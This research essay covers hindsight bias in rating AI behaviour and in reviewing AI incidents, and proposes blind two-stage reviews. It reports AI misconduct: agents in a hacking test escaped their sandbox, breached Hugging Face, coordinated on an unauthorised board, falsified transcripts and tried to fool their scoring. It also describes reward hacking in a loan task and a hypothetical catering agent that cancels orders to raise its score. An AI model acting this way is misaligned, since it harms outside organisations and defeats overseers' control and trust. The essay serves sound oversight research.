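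A result seems safer to use the better it measures what people want. In the shop, it measured this almost perfectly, because the customer needed 8K resolution and the result showed whether she got it. In the loan task, the result was whether the decision matched the data, and the easiest way to match the data was to discriminate. The chatbot that hid the cheaper dishwasher is in between, since the result measured part of what the customer wanted and the system neglected the rest.

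Farquhar and colleagues rank forms of approval by how much they depend on results. They consider it safest for overseers to approve a step only when they could finish the task from there themselves, but this would rule out many good plans. They expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the step will be without seeing what follows. Asking a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier because traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning the reason. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and observing the real result is equivalent to ordinary training.

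Neither study measured whether knowing a result makes raters unfair. In the MONA experiments, programs rather than people supplied the rewards, and the shopping results were fair evidence. The findings on outcome bias therefore add a separate objection to hindsight feedback, and this objection applies even if the system never tries to cheat.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Agents often take many steps before anything visibly succeeds or fails, and a rater who sees only the final result has to work out which step caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a similar problem in a naval game. They analysed data from 26 players, who each had five aircraft they could send to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with one AI adviser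 recommending numbers for defence and another for attack, and saw their final score at the end.

The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they launched defensive aircraft late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser recommended launching them at once and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, but after a bad game many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack. They seldom did this after a good game (*p* = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong part of their play. One explanation they suggest is that the players attributed the loss to too little defence and held aircraft back as a precaution.

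The evidence that delay caused the error is weak, because no group received immediate feedback for comparison. Parakh and Feigh also inferred what players blamed from what the players changed, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players explained themselves. They identified the best strategy from scores in this game, not from a proof, and players who departed from the advice then faced different situations from those who followed it. The players were also choosing their own next moves, and people rating AI behaviour may reason differently about someone else's.

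If raters make the same mistake, hindsight feedback on a long transcript could train a system to change a harmless habit and keep the harmful one. It would help to have raters judge each step before seeing what came next. They would see the transcript up to that point, including the results of earlier steps, since the system had those too.

### How often the rated cases end badly

The size of the problem also depends on which cases reach the raters. As an illustration, suppose that raters of AI behaviour react to results as the Dutch doctors did in the abdominal pain case. The doctors withheld their approval from 56% of the decisions after a bad result, 12% after a good one and 16% when they knew no result. If *b* is the share of rated actions that ended badly, then

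share marked down = *b* × 56% + (1 − *b*) × 12%

| Share of rated actions that ended badly | Share marked down by raters who know the result | Share marked down by blind raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| 9% | 16.0% | 16% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 16% |
| 50% | 34.0% | 16% |

Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally careful actions rated, and 5% of them end badly. Raters who know the outcomes mark down 142, close to the 160 that blind raters mark down. But if half of the actions end badly, the raters who know the outcomes mark down 340. A sample can easily contain that many bad outcomes if it comes from user complaints or a team that collects failures.

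Ratings can be unfair even when their average looks normal. Of the 50 actions that ended badly, raters who know the results mark down 28, while blind raters mark down eight. If bad results fall at random among similar actions, this only adds noise to what the reward model learns from. The harm is greater when some kinds of sensible action are riskier than others. Suppose restarting a faulty server is always the right choice but goes wrong 20% of the time, while another sensible action goes wrong 1% of the time. At the same rates, raters who know the results would mark down 20.8% of the restarts and 12.4% of the other actions, and the system would learn to avoid restarts.

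Showing raters good results can also teach a system to be careless. In the chest pain case, a good result tripled doctors' approval of poor care. Most careless actions, such as deleting files without making a backup, do no visible harm. Conversely, auditors received lower ratings for a justified check that found nothing, and an AI agent that stops to check may be penalised in the same way.

Comparing two outputs makes the effect stronger. A rater might compare two equally careful actions, one of which ended badly. If she judges each separately at the doctors' rates, prefers an action she approves of to one she doesn't, and otherwise picks at random, she will choose the one that ended well about 72% of the time. Only about one in ten random pairs has different outcomes when 5% of the actions in a sample ended badly, compared with half of pairs when half the actions did.

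A developer can correct for the sampling by weighting the ratings. If bad results make up half of the rated sample but 5% of real use, each bad case should count for 0.1 and each good one for 1.9. The share of actions marked down is then 14.2% again. Weighting takes almost no work, but it needs a reasonable estimate of how often things go wrong in real use, and it doesn't correct the unfair ratings of individual actions.

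### Parts of a rating form

Nobody appears to have tested the remedies for hindsight or outcome bias on people who rate AI behaviour. The case for using these remedies in a rating form therefore rests on experiments with doctors, students, jurors and judges.

The first choice is whether to hide the result. A program can cut the transcript at the action in question, which takes less work than preparing a patient's file by hand. The cut should also remove any success message the system produced itself. In the test-writing experiment, "all tests passed" meant little because the model had made the tests easy. The main drawback of hiding the result is that raters may approve bad outputs whose faults only the result would reveal, as the customers did in the shop. The developer can reduce this risk by giving raters facts the system had at the time, such as the table of features, or a tool for checking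 its claims.

If the result can't be hidden, the form can ask raters for one or two written reasons why each alternative result seemed possible, using only the transcript from before the action. If a rating takes three minutes and the reasons add two, 10,000 ratings take 833 hours instead of 500. The extra time is worthwhile only when raters know the result, since blind raters have no known result to argue against.

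Extra work can also distort the ratings. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. A form that asks for written reasons only when the rater disapproves may therefore produce more approvals, so forms should ask for the same amount of writing whatever the verdict.

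Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, so a developer should find out what its raters think of AI and avoid relying on enthusiasts alone.

The next part of the form could ask raters to estimate, before the result is known, the probability that the action will cause harm. This takes only a few seconds and lets the developer detect misleading outputs without showing any rater a result. Suppose that raters give 1,000 actions an average risk of 1%, and 50 of them turn out to cause harm. If the estimates were accurate, about 10 would have done so, so the raters have been missing something. As with the warehouse manager's forecasts, the check works only over many cases, and it needs reliable reports of harm.

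Rating outputs again once the result is known would show which ones had misled people. In the shopping study, customers' average satisfaction with the first chatbot fell by 1.09 points once they knew what they had bought. As in a blind review of a surgeon's work, raters should leave their first rating on the form and give the new fact behind any change. Repeating every rating would nearly double the work, so a developer might repeat only a random tenth.

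If developers train the system on the second ratings, they make its training depend on results again, which brought cheating back in the loan experiment. They could instead train only on the first ratings and use the second to decide which facts raters need at approval time. However, until the form improved, the system would keep whatever it gained from misleading the raters. Training on the second ratings may be the better choice for a shopping chatbot with a clear and complete measure of success.

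### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly have language models do the rating, as Liang and colleagues did. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a language model judge that rated the writing and not the result gave its highest ranking to the advisory system with the worst outcomes, which recommended too many interventions in fluent, confident prose. The study tested one family of judges on one task, and the researchers measured outcomes against a standard they had defined themselves.

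Model judges can also err in the other direction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a model ignores broken reasoning because the final answer is correct. This resembles outcome bias, although a correct answer to a sum is better evidence of sound reasoning than a good result is of a sound decision. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) measured 12 biases in six language models and found that the biases had more influence when the competing answers were close in quality. Outcomes likewise swayed emergency physicians most in middling cases.

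Direct evidence on hindsight bias in language models is only beginning to appear. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Malberg and others that tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight, and a 2026 study by Matsuura and others that found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. Neither study had a model rate another AI system's decisions.

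Jhang's own experiment follows Fischhoff's design closely. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. A model estimated the probability of a result without knowing what had happened. In separate calls, it was told that the result had occurred and asked what probability it would have given from the situation alone, sometimes with an instruction to set the result aside. In another call, it was told the result and asked the original question again. The right answer was then close to 100%, because the result had already occurred.

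Jhang subtracted the estimate made without knowing a result from the reconstruction made knowing it, then averaged the differences for the two results. Unlike a person, the same model can serve as both the foresight group and the hindsight group, because each call starts with no memory of the others. However, the situations come from a public dataset, so the expected answers may have been in a model's training data.

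Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce this and four other biases, but it did not do so consistently. Of 45 preregistered tests across the five biases, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum that Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was harmful. When asked for weighted estimates, the model gpt-oss-120b made larger errors in giving the probability of events it had just read had happened. In a later experiment on other biases, asking for weights increased the average error by 2 to 4 percentage points. A form for model judges should therefore ask for a single probability.

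Prompts that try to correct other biases in language models have had mixed results:

- *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that telling models to act as rational investors helped slightly. A four-step procedure for reasoning rationally did not help, and supplying the main findings of a famous 1979 paper on biased choices reduced rational answers by about 29%.
- In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on questions about the illusion of control, but lowered it by 13.4 points on the halo effect, in which one good quality colours the judgment of everything else.
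- *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested a relative of consider-the-opposite. ChatGPT agents decided on six gambles together instead of one after another, and the bias then appeared only in the gamble where the possible gain and loss were equal.
- *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a small model resisted several biases better when it reasoned before giving its verdict. These included favouring longer answers and the answer in a particular position, but not outcome or hindsight bias.

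The halo effect is the most worrying of these for a rating form, because a good result may similarly colour a rater's judgment of the decision behind it. It would be unwise to put a warning or list of questions written for people into a model's prompt without testing it there.

Hiding the result is a safer choice for model judges, since a developer can remove it from the prompt and start a fresh call. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to discrimination and flattery, withholding information instead of telling the model to ignore it. Withholding the result may still fail if the model learned about a well-known event during training. Jhang cites forecasting research by Li and others, which found that models have trouble acting as if they did not know about events that happened before their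 training ended.

Model judges also make the missing experiment easier to run. A developer could have the same model rate 500 transcripts three times each, with no result, a good result and a bad result, then repeat all three ratings with two written alternatives on the form. The 3,000 ratings would show what share of the bias the alternatives remove, and whether they shift ratings when the judge doesn't know the result.

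## How could an AI incident be reviewed without the result settling the verdict?

A developer can hide results from people who rate ordinary AI behaviour, but an incident review begins because somebody knows that something went wrong. At least one person has to trace the harm back to its causes, so the whole review can't be blind. Reviewers can still separate the questions they have to answer, because knowing the result helps with some and biases the answers to others.

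| Question | Should the reviewer know the result? |
|---|---|
| What happened, and why? | Yes, because the harm shows investigators where to look |
| Was the AI system's behaviour acceptable, given the information it had? | Not at first |
| Did the people overseeing it act reasonably? | Not at first, because they did not know the result either |
| What should change? | Yes, because the size of the harm determines how much prevention is worth |

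An investigator who has just traced a harm back to one person's decision is badly placed to judge how that decision looked at the time. Someone else should therefore judge the conduct of the system and its overseers.

### What reviewers do when they learn the ending

In the British study *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (2022), Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues gave groups of doctors a psychiatric case based on a real one from NHS England's public database of homicide investigations. Every group first discussed the patient's risk and how to manage it, using the same description, which did not mention how the case ended. Halfway through, the researchers told each group one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

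The doctors did not change the plans they favoured, but they saw the case differently. Those who learned that nothing had gone wrong thought far better of the original plan. Those who learned of the homicide pointed to parts of a letter about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned of the suicide talked about how hard it was to judge the risk to others and how sensitive they had been to it. The doctors also built stories to explain the ending they had heard, and became less sure of their own plans when it surprised them.

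These preliminary results come from ten participants, and the researchers analysed what people said instead of collecting ratings. The doctors had also discussed their plans with colleagues before they heard the ending, which may be why they kept to those plans. If so, the study gives some support to having reviewers commit to a judgement before they learn the outcome, since their reading of the file is likely to shift once they know it.

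*Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) reports that safety experts have long complained that hindsight makes accident investigators overlook how complex and unpredictable a situation was. Its own example is a training exercise in which two students treat a dizzy patient whose blood pressure starts to fall and who then goes into cardiac arrest. After watching a video of the exercise, the student in charge says he should have called for help much earlier, and the instructor agrees. But calling for help would have meant sending away the only other person in the room while the patient's condition was still unclear.

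Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing simulation exercises to discuss decisions before the outcome appears. They also warn that video playback may increase hindsight bias, because it shows events running smoothly towards their ending. Their article is a commentary, and they found no study of hindsight bias in simulation training. The warning is still relevant to incident reports, which usually contain a timeline of the events that led to the harm. A person on duty sees those events among many others that lead nowhere, so anyone judging that person should see all the day's alerts before reading the timeline.

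When someone has used an AI system to make a decision, reviewers may also have to judge whether that person would have done better without it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a radiologist who misses a cancer while using AI to read scans. A review concludes that she would have found it unaided and blames her for deferring to the software. Lehner and Yeo expect hindsight bias to make experts wrongly confident that they would have avoided such a mistake. They add that reviews routinely follow a missed cancer but rarely follow one found thanks to the software.

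### How developers review incidents now

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reviewed the incident itself, with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and published a technical report in August. Its staff examined records of the test and of the models' earlier training, and used AI tools to search the reasoning text and actions in millions of past runs.

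METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the AI agents had set up without permission. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. However, METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise.

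Nearly all the transcripts reached METR because a search had linked them to the incident. That is a sensible way to find out what happened, but it doesn't show how the agents involved differed from the rest. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the message board. METR had also agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI did compare the tasks that agents discussed on the message board with the full test. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed. This suggests that impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour, which nobody could have learned from one agent's transcript.

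Neither METR's description of its process nor OpenAI's report mentions a reviewer who judged the agents without knowing the result. This may have made little difference to the judgement of the agents' conduct. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A reviewer could have condemned that reasoning without knowing whether the attack succeeded.

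Hindsight is a greater danger when judging the people in charge. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff investigated a security alert and found agents misusing an internal service during the test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline and added new restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July.

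OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more strongly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Either description could be fair, but each combines decisions that people made with different information. The advice of 27 June and the resumption on 7 July need separate reviews, because by July the staff knew about a much more serious intrusion. To judge the June advice fairly, a reviewer would also need to know how many similar alerts had come to nothing, and OpenAI does not give that number.

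OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the breach. But it expanded that monitoring after the incident, and says hindsight helped it find this type of behaviour in its reviews of past runs. Catching the known case is therefore weak evidence of how well the system will catch the next one. It would help to know how often the system flags harmless runs.

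If staff receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This should make later reviews easier, because a reviewer can compare what staff did with a rule that existed before the result, instead of with her own idea of what a careful person would have done.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own transcripts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic says it began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It worked with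 Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it and is also conducting its own investigation.

This review did not start from a known harm. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Whether a run reached the internet is a question of fact, so the people searching for such runs did not need to be blind. Judging the conduct of Claude, or of the staff who set up the tests, is a separate task. Anthropic has plenty of runs to use for comparison, since the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, which leaves 141,000 others.

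### A review in two stages

Nobody appears to have tested a blind review of an AI incident. The procedure below combines methods that have worked elsewhere. To illustrate it, suppose a training centre uses an AI agent to manage its catering. On Monday at 16:00, the agent finds two orders from the same department for 40 lunches on Thursday and cancels one as a duplicate. At 17:00, the office manager receives a list of the 12 changes the agent made that day and approves it. On Thursday, two courses are running, and 40 people have no lunch.

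1. **Cut the record at each decision.** A coordinator who will not rate anything prepares one file on the agent and one on the manager. The agent's file contains the transcript up to and including the cancellation, with its reasoning text. The manager's file contains the list as she saw it at 17:00.
2. **Mix in similar cases that ended well.** The coordinator adds the four most recent transcripts in which the agent cancelled a supposed duplicate and nobody complained. She does the same with four other daily lists. Taking the most recent ones prevents her from choosing unusually good examples.
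3. **Rate all five.** Three reviewers from another site work separately. They rate each decision from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (clearly acceptable) on the information available then, and write down one other thing the agent or manager could have done, with its cost. They also report any case they recognise.
4. **Reveal the result.** The coordinator says which case led to the review, what happened and what investigators have learned since.
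5. **Record every change.** Reviewers may change a rating if they give the reason. The coordinator keeps both ratings.

The alternative in the third step differs from those in experiments on considering the opposite, because blind reviewers have no known result to argue against. Instead, they write on the form what else the agent could have done. For the cancelled lunches, a reviewer might write, "Ask the department whether it needs both orders, which takes two minutes." Once reviewers know about the missing lunches, they can add one reason from the original file why the cancellation might have caused no trouble.

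If each transcript takes 20 minutes, three reviewers need five hours in total to read all five, compared with one hour for the incident alone. That would be too much time to spend on missing lunches, and the centre could use one reviewer instead. It is a modest amount of time for an incident that might lead a developer to retrain a system or discipline an employee.

### Reading the ratings

Suppose that the three reviewers rate the agent's cancellations as follows.

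| Transcript | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing lunches | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Look-alike A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Look-alike B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Look-alike C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Look-alike D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |

The reviewers disliked the four harmless cancellations as much as the one that went wrong, so their objection is to the agent cancelling orders without asking. The centre should change the instruction that allowed this, or the developer should change the training that encouraged it. If the developer used only this incident as a training example of a mistake, the agent might learn to leave lunch orders alone but keep cancelling other orders without asking.

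If the look-alikes had averaged 4.3, the reviewers would have found something wrong with this transcript. Perhaps the two orders named different rooms and the agent ignored the difference. If all five transcripts had averaged above 4, the agent would have acted acceptably on the information it had. The centre would then have to give the agent better information, such as the course timetable, or accept an occasional missing lunch.

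Averages of three ratings are rough, so the centre should not read much into a half-point difference. It can also check how many reviewers picked the incident as the worst of the five transcripts. If the transcripts were equally good and each reviewer picked one at random, all three would pick the incident in only 1 of 125 reviews on average. At least two would pick it about 10% of the time, so two votes are much weaker evidence than three.

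The manager's lists should be reviewed the same way. Suppose the three reviewers get five minutes per list, as she did, and approve all five without noticing the cancelled lunches among the 12 changes. Three careful people have then missed the mistake, which undercuts any colleague's claim that a careful manager would have caught it. The centre would do better to show cancelled orders in full on the list than to reprimand her. The centre also learns whether another person would have made the same mistake, the question that worried Lehner and Yeo, without relying on anyone's confidence after the fact.

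After the reveal, two reviewers want to lower their ratings of the agent.

| Reviewer | First rating | Second rating | Reason given | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Forty people had no lunch | Keeps the first rating as the verdict, because the harm adds nothing about how the agent decided |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | None | Nothing |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | In an earlier session, the agent had opened a timetable showing two courses on Thursday | Accepts the change, because the agent had this information before it acted |

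Reviewer 3's reason also shows that the file wrongly left out the earlier session. The coordinator should check whether the agent had opened a timetable before the other four cancellations too.

The harm that the coordinator set aside still counts when the centre decides what to change. Suppose that one in 50 supposed duplicates is a genuine order, and that asking about each one takes two minutes. The centre would spend 100 minutes of staff time, or about £33 at £20 an hour, to prevent one such mistake. Forty emergency lunches at £8 each cost £320, so asking is clearly worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if the typical mistake were one missing sandwich.

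### What if the harm reveals a hidden aim?

A transcript cut off before the outcome can make a dishonest system look honest. Suppose the developer scores the catering agent on how few orders remain open at the end of each day, and the agent has learned to cancel orders to improve its score. In the transcript it writes only "Duplicate, cancelling," which blind reviewers would see as an understandable mistake. The missing lunches might lead an investigator to read the whole month's logs, which nobody would otherwise have checked, and find that the agent cancels far more orders in the last hour before scoring.

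The Hugging Face incident shows that this is a practical problem. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR also had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them to understand how the agents were cooperating. A reviewer with five separate transcripts would not see that cooperation.

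The second stage exists partly for this reason. Investigators who know the result from the start still read everything, including what other agents were doing, and the developer can shut down a dangerous system without waiting for the blind reviewers' ratings. When the investigators find a hidden aim, they present the evidence at the reveal, and the reviewers can change a 4 to a 1. The developer also learns from the original 4 that reasonable people approved the action on the record they had. They would probably approve the next one too, so the developer needs better monitoring as well as a better-behaved system.

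Blind reviewers may also catch more than the objection assumes. METR and OpenAI both report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident often wrote in their reasoning text that they were trying to fool the test's scoring program. Reviewers who read that text would have seen the aim before any harm occurred. Catching it this way depends on AI systems continuing to write down their real reasons, which nobody can guarantee.

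The reveal brings hindsight back, though, and an investigator who suspects deception can read it into ordinary phrases. Comparing transcripts with the look-alikes helps less here than it does with ratings. If the agent wrote "one fewer order open" in all five transcripts, the phrase might be harmless, or the agent might have had the same bad aim every time. New tests are better evidence. The developer could give the agent 100 ambiguous pairs of orders on days when the developer counts open orders and 100 on days when it doesn't, and make sure the agent knows which days are which. If the agent cancels 30 on the first kind of day and 10 on the second, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models break into systems outside their task, but used it to compare safeguards rather than to look for hidden aims.

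Concealment is a bigger worry when AI models are used as reviewers. METR's investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried its summaries were too charitable. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

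In a serious case, investigators should choose a few decisions for blind rating. If they picked 20 decisions and cut each file to a length that takes 20 minutes to read, three reviewers each rating five files per decision would need 100 hours in total. For comparison, METR's three investigators would have spent about 144 hours on site in total if they worked eight-hour days. Blind ratings would add little where an agent wrote that it knew it was breaking the rules. They are more useful for judgement calls, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue.

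### Could software flag hindsight in a draft report?

Even if reviewers judge fairly, the person who writes the report may make the result sound inevitable. A developer could have a language model check the draft for such wording. Fettach and De Bie (2026) ran the closest test of this in *BAIT*, asking six models to find passages in news articles that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader.

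Their guide for human annotators defines hindsight wording as text that presents a known outcome as obvious beforehand, understating the uncertainty at the time. Typical signs are phrases such as "they should have known" and lists of early warnings that leave out the reasons people had for doubt. An account that admits the earlier uncertainty does not count. OpenAI's remark about the benefit of hindsight probably wouldn't count either, although a search for the word "hindsight" would flag it.

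Two annotators marked 50 articles, and a third person settled the final labels. Eleven articles contained hindsight wording. Fettach and De Bie scored the models with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses articles or flags the wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + articles that contain the wording)

After seeing ten annotated examples, five of the models scored between 0.42 and 0.62 on hindsight wording. A model that flagged eight articles, six of them correctly, would score 0.63, so even the best model missed around five of the 11 articles that contained such wording. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.13 and flagged fewer than two articles on average, so it found about one of the 11.

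The models were much worse at finding the biased passages. Across all nine biases, the best model's F1 for this was 0.22, compared with 0.50 between the two annotators. Of the nine, hindsight bias had the highest annotator agreement on whether an article contained it, but the lowest on which words showed it. A tool might therefore do better to flag whole paragraphs.

These figures may not apply to incident reports, which are longer and more technical than news articles, and 11 articles are too few to rank the models reliably. Fettach and De Bie also gave the models a one-line definition of each bias instead of the full guide, so better instructions might raise the scores. For now, a developer can't assume a draft is free of hindsight bias just because the software found none. A flagged paragraph is still worth rereading, since that takes only a minute or two.

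Each flagged sentence needs a dated fact, because an editor can delete "should have known" and leave the unfair judgement in place. For example, "The manager should have noticed the cancelled lunches" could become "The list that the manager approved at 17:00 on Monday contained 12 changes and did not show the details of cancelled orders". If the writer can't find a fact from before the incident to support the criticism, she should remove the criticism.
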